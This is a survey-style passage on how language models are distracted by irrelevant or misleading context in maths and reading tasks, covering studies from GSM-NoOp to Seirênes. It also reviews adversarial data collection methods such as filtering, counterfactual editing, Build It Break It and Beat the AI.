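By 2023 researchers were mostly testing large language models, which answer a written prompt without fine-tuning on the task. For *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and added one irrelevant sentence to each, just before the final question. In one problem, Jeanne needs tickets for three fairground rides, and the added sentence is "Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day." A model has to work out which numbers matter, whereas a SQuAD model had to choose between spans of text.

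Shi and colleagues varied the topic of the sentence, whether it mentioned someone connected to a person in the problem, and the size of its number. This produced 58,052 altered problems, of which they used a random 4,000. They report two scores. *Micro accuracy* is the share of altered problems that the model solves. *Macro accuracy* is the share of original problems for which it solves every altered version:

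macro accuracy = (1/|B|) × Σ [1 if all versions of b are solved, otherwise 0]

B is the set of original problems, and the sum runs over each problem b in it.

The main model tested was Codex, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. With a *chain-of-thought* prompt, which contains a worked example with its intermediate steps, Codex solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Its macro accuracy was 6%.

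The 23-point fall in micro accuracy is a better measure than the 6%, which counts only problems solved in every version. Each problem had about 40 versions, so a model that made random errors on only 2% of them would solve all 40 just 45% of the time. The 23-point fall may still be slightly too large, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods solved.

The failures resemble those on SQuAD. Codex solved 80.7% of the problems when the added sentence was on an unrelated topic, such as somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on the same topic as the problem. Sentences also did more harm if they mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, while the size of the number made little difference. Models sometimes used the irrelevant number in their calculations, but not always. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months,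 so a year's supply costs $48. After a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months was added, Codex answered $96, as if each bar lasted one month.

Several simple measures helped:

- Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised micro accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%.
- Putting an irrelevant sentence in the worked example raised it to 76.8%.
- Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer raised it to 88.1%.

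At least one of Codex's 20 samples had the correct answer for 99.7% of the problems, but the added sentence made Codex less likely to find it on a single attempt.

Shi and colleagues also tried the instruction on questions about long reports of football games, which naturally contain facts irrelevant to a given question. It improved scores there too, by one to three points.

### GSM-NoOp

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made a harder version of this test. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers could vary, and generated 50 versions of each. For the GSM-NoOp ("no operation") part of the dataset, they added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The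 correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Accuracy (%) | Without the clause | With the clause | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 22.3 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

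All of these models are now old, but even among them the drop in performance varied greatly. It was smallest for o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

The remedies that had helped Codex did not work here. In one test, Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, in the prompt. In another, they used eight solved GSM-NoOp questions. Neither brought Llama 3 8B or Phi-3 back to its ordinary score, although the first did help some weaker models. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason formally. In that data, nearly every fact in a maths problem is needed to solve it, so a model tends to turn each one into an operation. For example, models often multiplied when a question contained the word "discount", whatever the context.

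Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in 2025 that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used the wrong significance test, and that with a better one the models' drops in accuracy from GSM8K to the templated questions were not significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions. But the dispute concerns questions with new names and numbers and no extra clause. The drops on GSM-NoOp are much larger, and the choice of test is unlikely to explain them.

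### Irrelevant, misleading or ambiguous

More seriously, some of the GSM-NoOp answers marked wrong may not have been wrong. Added text can be *irrelevant*, like the neighbour's trip to the bus station, or it can *resemble an answer* or a step towards one, like the sentence about Jeff Dean and the Champ Bowl. Both make valid tests because the correct answer stays the same. But added text can also make the question *ambiguous*, so that a sensible person might give a different answer. A low score on such questions doesn't show that the model misread them.

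The kiwi question seems valid, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. Another GSM-NoOp question describes a purchase of 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. It asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins", or words close to that. The expected answer is $60. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items first and answered $39. The donation doesn't affect what the loaves cost, but a reader could reasonably assume that a condition in the question is meant to matter. Jia and Liang tested their distractors on people, but Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores that would settle such cases. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant facts made some children and adults less accurate too.

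Related text can even help a model. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes a test in which a small Llama model had to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its top guesses included "love" and "football", but they shifted to "Spanish" and similar words when a sentence about Russia's main language came first. Irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the score of the correct word in most of the models tested. Averaging over all kinds of added text would therefore mix helpful and harmful effects.

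Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, rebuilt GSM-NoOp because the original questions were not public, and added the controls it lacked. They used a language model to generate candidate clauses, chose among them by hand, and checked a sample to make sure the correct answer had not changed. They also wrote harmless clauses of the same length, some with the same numbers and some with none.

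Llama 3.3 70B solved 95.0% of the questions with no added clause, 94.1% with a harmless clause that contained no number, 89.8% with a harmless clause that contained a number, and 78.0% with a NoOp clause. So extra length barely lowered accuracy and an extra number lowered it a little, but most of the loss came from what the NoOp clause seemed to imply.

Gemma 2 9B lost 30 points on the rebuilt questions, compared with 57 in the original study. The prompts differed, so the clauses may not account for the whole gap. Still, one would expect a smaller drop if some of the original clauses had made their questions unclear.

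Qu and Gomes also looked for where in the network the error arises. They ran Llama on a question with a harmless clause, then copied its activations for the question text into a run on the NoOp version, which it had answered incorrectly. Copying them at or before layer 22 of 80 fully transferred the harmless version's effect on the answer, but by layer 36 only a tenth of the effect transferred. On ordinary problems, the model selects which operations to perform between those two layers, so the NoOp clause seems to disrupt that selection before any arithmetic takes place.

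They then found 134 attention heads (components that move information between words) that worked against using the clause. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the failures, while doubling the output of the same number of randomly chosen heads corrected 19%. This counts against the idea that the model merely matches surface patterns, because most of the solution process remains orderly and one identifiable stage goes wrong. It doesn't settle whether the model reasons in the formal sense that Mirzadeh and colleagues mean.

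### Reasoning models and long prompts

Newer models are given much more than one paragraph, including search results, earlier conversation and the output of other programs. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets with distracting text added. The added text was a random document, a random chat history, or a *hard negative*, which is a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant to the question. The table gives some results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in 2025.

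| Text added | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Questions across several documents (MuSiQue) | Retail customer service with tools | Average of 11 datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.7 | 87.3 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| Random document | 81.3 | 85.0 | 70.4 | 70.8 |
| Random chat history | 83.3 | 84.9 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| Hard negative | 83.2 | 37.4 | 25.2 | 48.0 |

The effect depended heavily on the task. In competition maths, hard negatives did no more damage than random text. On questions that required facts from several documents, random text hardly mattered, but hard negatives lowered scores by 50 points. Some of that loss may reflect ambiguous questions rather than a weakness in the model, since two documents can disagree without either being obviously wrong. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped to solve the problem, but that doesn't ensure that a person would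 still know which document to believe.

Lee and colleagues' headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, also needs careful interpretation. It comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It is also based on a harmonic mean across datasets, which a single very low score can drag down, such as the model's 0.8 on the retail task with hard negatives. With an ordinary mean, the model's fall is about 45%, which is still large.

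A few misleading passages may cause most of the drop in performance. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) kept the length of a long prompt fixed and varied the share of its filler that consisted of hard distractors. Across most models and datasets, a disproportionate part of the total drop came as that share rose from zero to 10%. A search system that removes most of the misleading passages but leaves a few may therefore gain little.

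Plainly irrelevant text now does much less harm, at least in simple problems. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to make a four-step deduction while ignoring up to 128 irrelevant rules. Most of the open-weight models tested were stable with 32 irrelevant rules, and several, including Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 27B, made no errors even with 128. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64 rules, even though it was trained for long reasoning, while some models without that training were unaffected.

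Fewer of these tests include the strongest models, so it is harder to tell how well they ignore distractors. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) includes some of them, but it scrambles the layout of maths problems and adds no distractors, so it measures something closer to oversensitivity. It reports average losses of only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and much larger losses for open-weight models.

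### Training against distractors that change

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model. With hard negatives, its average score was 24.6. Better prompting raised the score to 25.0, while fine-tuning on examples with distractors lowered it to 16.7, apparently because the model lost some other abilities. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to problems it attempts itself, raised the score to 31.5. Adding a reward for identifying the useful text in the prompt raised it to 33.4.

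Training on distractors can also work for maths problems. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems in which they controlled exactly how many irrelevant facts appeared and where they connected to the solution. Training with strong distractors improved performance on problems like those in training and on problems of a different kind.

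Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, came closest to the method that Jia and Liang had thought infeasible for text. One language model plays two roles: it writes misleading hints for maths problems, and it tries to solve the problems with and without those hints. The reward for a hint h on a question q is the fall in the model's success rate:

reward(q, h) = p(q) − p(q, h)

Here p(q) is the share of attempts that succeed without the hint, and p(q, h) is the share that succeed with it. The reward is highest when the model usually solves the problem without the hint but fails after reading it. As the solver improves, old hints stop producing rewards, so the model has to find new ones.

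For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with fixed sets of hints written in advance. They counted the training steps at which hints lowered the success rate by more than 5 points. When the model itself had written the fixed hints, the share of such steps fell from 8.7% in the first half of training to 3.9% in the second. When the stronger Gemini 3 Flash had written them, the share fell from 3.9% to 1.0%. With hints that kept changing, it rose slightly, from 18.4% to 20.4%. The solver had evidently learned to get past the fixed hints, much as BiDAF had learned AddSent's pattern.

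The new training raised Qwen3 4B's average on seven maths benchmarks without hints from 47.8 to 58.0, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the same budget reached 53.7 at best. Robustness to distractors from other sources improved less consistently. The drop in score caused by added distractors shrank from 9.4 to 4.9 points on a general knowledge test and from 19.0 to 16.2 on a science test. On school maths problems with irrelevant sentences, the drop stayed at about 3 points, which left little room for improvement. Codex lost 23 points on similar problems in 2023.

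The hints also affected much stronger models. GPT-5.1's average fell from 39.6 to 35.7, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.4 to 73.2. GPT-5.1's scores were unusually low even without hints, so Zhang and colleagues probably ran it with little or no extended reasoning, and the result may not hold with longer reasoning. Most of the hints they examined began with a correct step and then made a false assumption, for example that two equal areas in a figure meant the whole figure was symmetrical. Such hints are harder to dismiss than an irrelevant detail like a neighbour's trip to the bus station, but the test is still valid because a false hint doesn't change the answer to a maths problem.

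## Questions written to defeat a live model

Most of the distractors described so far came from rules, templates or language models, which limits their variety. People can think of many more ways to make a question hard, and they usually notice when one has become unfair. In adversarial data collection, the writer sees the live model's answer to each attempt and can use it to plan the next one.

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the task with a SQuAD passage about varmint hunting, the killing of animals regarded as pests. The passage lists common varmints, such as rodents and coyotes, and mentions wolves, which once counted as varmints but are now protected. It also describes the nutria, a rodent so damaging in Louisiana that the state introduced a bounty. An ordinary question would be "Which rodent led Louisiana to introduce a bounty?" The table uses invented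 examples based on this passage to compare adversarial data collection with four methods that are easy to confuse with it.

| Method | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic attack | A program alters the input but not the correct answer | Adds "The beaver led Alabama to introduce a bounty" to the passage; the answer is still "nutria" |
| Adversarial filtering | A program keeps, from finished examples, only those that a model gets wrong | Keeps two of ten finished questions about the passage |
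| Active learning | A model selects unlabelled items for people to label | Selects "What determines whether a species is a varmint?" and a person marks the answer |
| Editing | A person makes a small change that makes a different answer correct | Changes "Which animals were once considered varmints?" to "Which animals are commonly considered varmints?" |
| Adversarial data collection | A person writes new questions and sees the model's answers | After the model gets the nutria question right, writes "Which former pest may people no longer hunt freely?"; the model answers "nutria" instead of "wolves" |

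*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) points out that active learning normally requires a supply of unlabelled items, and that workers only label what the algorithm selects. Adversarial data collection has no such supply, and the worker decides what to ask. Filtering and editing were both serious alternatives to having people write questions against a live model.

### Filtering finished examples

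*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to remove annotation artifacts from a test of common sense. Each of its 113,000 questions gives the start of a video caption, such as a woman taking a seat at a piano, and four possible continuations. One comes from the real caption, and a language model wrote the other three.

For each caption, the language model first wrote 1,023 wrong endings. The filter then repeated these steps:

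1. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a classifier f on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the test part, find the wrong endings that are easy, meaning that f(real ending) > f(wrong ending).
4. Replace up to two of them per question with unused endings to which f gives a higher score.

The classifiers used only superficial features such as length and word choice. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance, so the remaining wrong endings resembled the real ones in style. Crowdworkers then removed endings that were gibberish or made too much sense. People got 88% of the finished questions right, while the best models tested got less than 60%.

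BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that it still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone, without the start of the caption. The machine-written endings evidently had a recognisable style that the weaker classifiers in the filter had missed. Using BERT itself as the filter didn't solve the problem. Its accuracy stayed at about 75% however many endings the program swapped, apparently because every ending from that language model was recognisable.

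HellaSwag used BERT as the filter, paired it with a better text generator, and added longer passages from how-to articles. BERT scored 47.3% on the resulting dataset, and people scored 95.6%. An older model that had scored 59% on SWAG fell to 33.3% on HellaSwag, although it had played no part in the filtering. How long a filtered dataset stays hard therefore depends on both the model that writes the wrong answers and the model that filters them.

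The original algorithm can't be used on a dataset like SNLI, which has no surplus of alternative answers. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, which works on finished examples and doesn't retrain a large network in every round. It converts each example into a vector once, using RoBERTa. It then trains simple classifiers on many random parts of the data, tests them on the rest, and gives each example i a predictability score:

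p(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i

AFLite deletes the examples with the highest scores and repeats this on the rest. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) used it to reduce SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. The best model's accuracy fell from 92% to about 62%, even though its training and test data had gone through the same filter.

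HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on word overlap. Training RoBERTa on data filtered by AFLite, instead of the full dataset, raised its accuracy on the three types of misleading pair in HANS from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Training on a random sample of the same size gave much lower scores than training on the full dataset, so the gain came from which examples AFLite kept. On most other out-of-distribution tests, filtered and full data gave scores within about three points of each other, and the full data sometimes gave the higher score.

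Filtering takes little work because it reuses examples that people or programs have already written, but it can't add new ones. If no SNLI writer thought of a particular kind of inference, filtering SNLI won't produce it.

### Editing examples to change the answer

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to edit texts instead of writing new ones. A worker might have to make a negative film review positive while changing as little as possible. For SNLI, workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one worker changed the hypothesis from "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which turned entailment into contradiction.

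The aim was to separate the words that determine the label from those that tend to accompany it. If horror films get worse reviews on average, a classifier may learn to treat the word "horror" as negative. Editing a review changed its label but not the film's genre, so a classifier trained on both versions can't use the genre to predict the label. One neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews and 55.7% of edited ones correctly. After training on both, it scored 81.7% on the originals and 92.0% on the edited reviews. For SNLI, a hypothesis-only model trained on the combined data did little better than guessing, presumably because the same hypothesis now occurred with different labels.

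In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used similar edits for testing. They recommend that a dataset's creators take examples from its test set and write several close variants of each, most with a different correct answer. A model gets full credit for such a *contrast set* only if it answers every variant correctly. On ten datasets, models did worse on the variants than on the original tests, by as much as 25%.

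Gardner and colleagues call automatic attacks almost the opposite of contrast sets. An attack like AddSent keeps the correct answer the same and is meant to change the model's answer, whereas an edit in a contrast set changes the correct answer and tests whether the model's answer changes too. Both can reveal overstability, but a contrast set does so more directly.

Gardner and colleagues also kept models out of the writing process. They argued that writers who see a model's answers will drift towards that model's quirks, and that their examples will reveal less about the task. This is a serious objection to adversarial data collection. Researchers can test it by checking whether questions written against one model are also hard for other models, and whether training on those questions helps other models.

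### Build It Break It

Bartolo and colleagues trace writing against a model to at least 2013, when Richardson, Burges and Renshaw alluded to the idea in a paper on reading tests. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues made an early attempt to organise it in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017), which adapted a computer security competition into a contest called Build It Break It. Builders supplied systems that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Breakers looked at the systems' output on some sample sentences, then took other sentences and changed each one slightly to make a pair. They could not test their own sentences on the systems, so they were not yet working against a live model.

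A pair *broke* a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong. For example, the organisers suggested pairing "I love this movie!" with "I'm mad for this movie!", since a simple system might treat "mad" as negative. The pairs were meant to help diagnose failures. If two sentences differ in only one respect and the system handles only one of them, that difference probably caused the failure.

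Four teams of breakers tested six systems, and between 24% and 29% of the sentence pairs broke each one. This understates how often the systems failed, because a system that got both sentences wrong did not count as broken. One pair broke all six by changing "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", which made a negative remark positive. To score a team, the organisers multiplied the share of its pairs that broke each system by that system's ordinary accuracy, then averaged the results. The two teams that relied on linguistic knowledge scored 31.2 and 28.7, while the two that used programs to generate their changes scored 19.3 and 7.5.

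With so few teams, this is only weak evidence that people are better than programs at finding failures. The breakers also supplied the labels, and Ettinger and colleagues later found some of them questionable. If a label is wrong, a system can lose a point for a correct answer. They recommended that other people check disputed labels in future contests, and such checks became a standard part of adversarial data collection.

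### Trivia writers who could see the model's evidence

In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues gave writers a live model and showed them what influenced its answers. The writers wrote questions for Quizbowl, a quiz for American schools and universities. Each question moves from hard clues to easy ones, and players can interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The writers were quiz enthusiasts who already knew how to write a difficult but fair question.

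As a writer typed, the program displayed the model's five best guesses and highlighted the words that contributed most to its answer. There were two models in the loop: a search engine that matched clues to old questions, and a neural network. For the neural network, the importance of word i was approximately

importance(i) = (∂f/∂vᵢ) · vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the vector that represents the word, and f is the model's score for its answer. The product estimates how much the score would fall if the word were missing.

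In one example, a writer began a question about Johannes Brahms by mentioning Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who is named in Brahms's Wikipedia article. The system immediately answered correctly. The writer replaced the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the system's answer changed to Chopin. The title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" led the system back to the correct answer, but the writer could avoid this by giving the title in German.

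The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. Wallace and colleagues tested 60 of them on experienced players, who answered 89.7% correctly, compared with 84.2% of 60 ordinary championship questions. That difference could be due to chance, but the players also answered the new questions earlier, so the new questions were at least no harder for people. But a neural network that the writers had not targeted answered only 32.4% of the new questions correctly, compared with 54.1% of ordinary ones.

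Whether the questions transferred depended on which model they were written against. Those written against the search engine were also hard for the neural networks, but those written against the neural network hardly affected the search engine. Some of the neural network's failures were accidents of the kind that Gardner and colleagues worry about. For example, it recognised a clue in a question about Tiananmen Square, but failed to once the writer added a clue that was new to it, "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster of Communist leaders. Such additions made little difference to the search engine. AddSent and AddAny had shown a similar difference in transfer.

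Wallace and colleagues also held live matches. In 2017 a system from the company Studio Ousia had beaten a team of expert players 475 points to 200 on ordinary questions. On questions written against the search engine, it lost to a comparable team 300 to 30.

Writers said the display was most useful for exposing stock clues. One had not realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a standard clue for the Congress of Vienna until the model recognised it at once. In some cases, writers changed highlighted words repeatedly and still failed to trick the neural network. The evidence for the display's value comes from interviews and records of edits, so it doesn't show how well the writers would have done without it.

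### The writing loop in "Beat the AI"

Quiz enthusiasts are too few to write a large training set. Bartolo and colleagues used ordinary crowdworkers and kept the task as close to SQuAD as possible, so that they could compare the new questions with the old. They trained three models on SQuAD (BiDAF and the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa) and collected a separate dataset against each. The loop worked as follows:

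1. The worker reads a SQuAD passage, writes a question about it and highlights the answer.
2. The model reads the passage and the question and predicts an answer.
3. The program computes the F1 score between the two answers. If it is above 40%, the model wins and the worker tries again.
4. Otherwise the worker wins, and the question goes on to the quality checks.

The model's answer did not have to match the worker's exactly, because two different spans can both be right. If the worker highlights "New York" and the model predicts "New York City", F1 is 0.8 and the model's answer counts as correct. Requiring an exact match would have rewarded workers when they and the model disagreed only about where the answer ends.

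But word overlap can't always distinguish a harmless difference from an important one. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022) describes 100 questions written under the same rule. One was about what a film producer was working on. The correct answer was a sequel to "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the model named only the original film. That answer also has an F1 of 0.8 under SQuAD's scoring rules, so no threshold could accept "New York City" and reject the wrong film. Romero Diaz and colleagues counted 45 successes and thought the model was also wrong in another 10 cases that the program scored in its favor.

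This kind of error leaves good questions out of the dataset without adding any bad ones. It also affects how people write questions. Romero Diaz and colleagues noticed that the model preferred short answers and exploited this by asking for a "full location", for example. They thought many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use in practice.

### Checking the questions

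Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 questions against each model: 10,000 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing. The project cost about $27,000, or roughly 75 cents per question. They paid $2 per task, which took nine to twelve minutes on average and involved writing up to five questions that the model answered incorrectly.

Of the 1,386 workers who completed the training exercise, 752 qualified. Bartolo and colleagues then read a sample of each worker's tasks. For a worker who had completed n tasks, the size of the sample was

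⌊5 × log₁₀(n) + 1⌋

This means 11 of the first 100 tasks and 16 of the first 1,000. If fewer than 80% were acceptable, they discarded everything the worker had written, which happened to 99 workers.

Three other people tried to answer each development and test question. Bartolo and colleagues kept the question if at least one of them gave a matching answer. This is a lenient standard, but each dataset still lost between 12% and 17% of these questions. The training questions did not go through this check, so a similar share of them may be unclear or have a wrong answer.

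| Model in the loop | Its F1 on SQuAD | Attempts that beat it (%) | Questions another person could answer (%) | Human F1 on the test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4 | 88.0 | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0 | 82.6 | 73.7 |

Workers beat the stronger models less often, but they still beat RoBERTa in 44% of attempts, even though its SQuAD score was higher than the published human score. Some of these wins were not real model failures because the questions were unanswerable. If 82.6% of the winning questions were answerable, workers validly beat RoBERTa in about 36% of attempts and BiDAF in about 52%.

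The questions also became harder for people. Human scores, which come from one randomly chosen person per question, fell by almost five points between the BiDAF and RoBERTa datasets. The fall probably reflects both questions that require more thought and questions that are less clear. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that the two are difficult to separate. A model's weakness on these datasets therefore shouldn't be measured by how far it falls short of 100.

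### Does a retrained copy make the same mistakes?

Each dataset contains only questions that its model in the loop got wrong. On its own test set, each of the three models had an exact match score of zero and an F1 between 5 and 6, because some answers overlapped slightly with the right one. But a network's weights depend partly on chance, because training starts from random numbers and takes the examples in a random order. Bartolo and colleagues trained ten new copies of each model on the same SQuAD data, changing only these random elements.

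| Model | F1 of the copy in the loop | Average F1 of ten retrained copies | Average exact match of the retrained copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiDAF | 5.5 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| BERT | 5.3 | 29.4 | 18.9 |
| RoBERTa | 5.9 | 26.7 | 16.1 |

Up to a fifth of the questions therefore worked only because of an accident of one training run. The large majority exploited a more stable weakness, since the new copies also failed on them. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models in the loop at once, which would make it harder for a worker to fool the system through the quirks of a single copy.

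The retrained copies' scores are also a useful baseline. If retraining alone brings RoBERTa to 26 or 27 F1 on its own dataset, a new kind of training data has to raise the score above that to show that the model has learned anything.

### Learning from questions that beat another model

Bartolo and colleagues next trained each model on 10,000 questions from one dataset at a time. For comparison, they trained them on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages, so neither the amount of data nor the choice of passage can explain the differences. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores, averaged over ten runs.

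| Training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

RoBERTa's score on the questions that had defeated it rose from 22.1 to 39.9 after training on questions written against the much weaker BiDAF, and to 41.0 after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. The last two scores differ by less than the normal variation between runs, and both are well above the retrained copies' 26.7. These results partly answer Gardner and colleagues' objection. Workers did exploit the quirks of particular models, but most of what RoBERTa learned from the new questions did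 not depend on which model they had been written to beat.

A stronger model in the loop did not produce better training data overall. RoBERTa scored higher after training on questions written to defeat BiDAF than after training on questions written to defeat RoBERTa, except on the test set written to defeat RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues think that beating a strong model pushes workers further from ordinary questions, or that RoBERTa has trouble learning from questions designed to defeat it. Unclear questions may also contribute, since people could answer fewer of those written against RoBERTa.

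BiDAF learned almost nothing from any of the new datasets. Training it on questions written to defeat it, instead of on SQuAD, lowered its F1 on such questions from 15.7 to 11.6 and its F1 on SQuAD from 54.3 to 20.9. Jia and Liang had successfully trained BiDAF to resist distractors, but those distractors all followed one pattern. Varied questions written by people seem to require the knowledge that BERT and RoBERTa gain in pre-training.

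Bartolo and colleagues also used two datasets from other researchers, keeping only the questions whose answer is a single span of the passage. DROP emphasises numbers and comparisons, while Natural Questions contains real questions that people typed into a search engine. Training on any of the three new datasets raised RoBERTa's score on DROP by at least 11 points. This gain is less impressive because DROP was also collected with BiDAF in the loop, and their BiDAF questions contain an unusual number of comparisons.

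Natural Questions is a more independent test because nobody wrote its questions to beat a model. On this test, RoBERTa gained 4.1 points from training on the BiDAF questions and lost 1.2 from training on the RoBERTa questions. BERT gained 1.6 points from the BiDAF questions and lost 5.8 from the RoBERTa questions. Adversarially collected questions could therefore replace SQuAD questions without harm if the model in the loop was weak, but they offered little advantage on questions people actually ask. The SQuAD questions also came from different workers in a different year, and later researchers assigned writers at random to compare adversarial and standard data collection more cleanly.

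The losses on ordinary questions disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the new questions to the full SQuAD training set instead of training on them alone. After training on SQuAD and all three new datasets, RoBERTa scored 86.9 on SQuAD, slightly above the 86.3 it reached with SQuAD alone. It scored 52.7 on the questions written against it, about twice the retrained copies' score but 21 points below the human score.

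The same RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the BiDAF questions, about four points below the human score. The BiDAF dataset was therefore nearly obsolete as a test by the time it appeared, though it was still the best of the three for training. One response is to collect data in rounds, retraining the model and writing new questions against it each time.

### Assistants that suggest questions

As models improve, each new failure takes longer to find. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues had crowdworkers write questions against a version of ELECTRA trained on SQuAD, the three datasets from *Beat the AI* (together called AdversarialQA) and machine-generated questions. The crowdworkers received a bonus for each valid question that the model got wrong. They took a median of 61.5 seconds per question, but the *verified model error rate*, the share of written examples that the model got wrong and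 other people confirmed as correctly labelled, was only 1.86%.

The rate is far below the 44% of attempts that fooled RoBERTa in the earlier study, partly because the model was stronger and the checks were stricter. The rate also depends on effort. Romero Diaz and colleagues, who have postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing, fooled a related model with 45 of their 100 questions, before any outside check. Working alone, they needed almost 26 minutes for each success.

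To speed up the work, Bartolo and colleagues added a second model, the *generative annotation assistant*. It is a language model trained to write a question when given a passage and an answer. Workers could accept its suggestion, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. The study compared three ways of choosing which suggestions to show:

- *Likelihood* puts first the questions that the assistant considers most probable, which tend to be simple and well formed.
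- *Adversarial selection* puts first the questions on which the model in the loop scores worst.
- *Uncertainty*, an idea from active learning, puts first the questions on which the model in the loop is least confident.

Bartolo and colleagues collected 2,000 checked questions in each of 20 settings and trained a new ELECTRA model on each set. In some settings, the program suggested the answer as well as the question. The table shows the two baselines and three of the best settings. MRQA is a collection of question answering datasets from other sources.

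| Setting | Seconds per question | Verified model error rate (%) | Minutes per verified failure | F1 on questions written against RoBERTa | F1 on MRQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard collection, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63 | 192 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Model in the loop, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86 | 81 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Likelihood, assistant trained on AdversarialQA | 38.5 | 5.63 | 16 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
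| Adversarial selection, same assistant | 44.2 | 9.46 | 11 | 30.3 | 55.2 |
| Adversarial selection, assistant also trained on SQuAD | 56.3 | 9.53 | 13 | 29.3 | 55.5 |

All three assisted settings in the table include suggested answers. The fastest reduced the time per question by 37%, and workers in the setting with the highest model error rate fooled the model about five times as often as unassisted workers did. Most of the speed gain depended on suggesting answers as well as questions. When the assistant suggested only questions, adversarial selection made workers slightly slower, probably because the suggested questions needed more editing.

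Suggestions also helped when workers were not trying to fool a model. In standard data collection, an assistant trained only on SQuAD and used with adversarial selection raised the verified model error rate from 0.63% to 4.02%, which is higher than unassisted workers achieved with the model in the loop. However, the model still influenced the questions because it determined which suggestions the workers saw.

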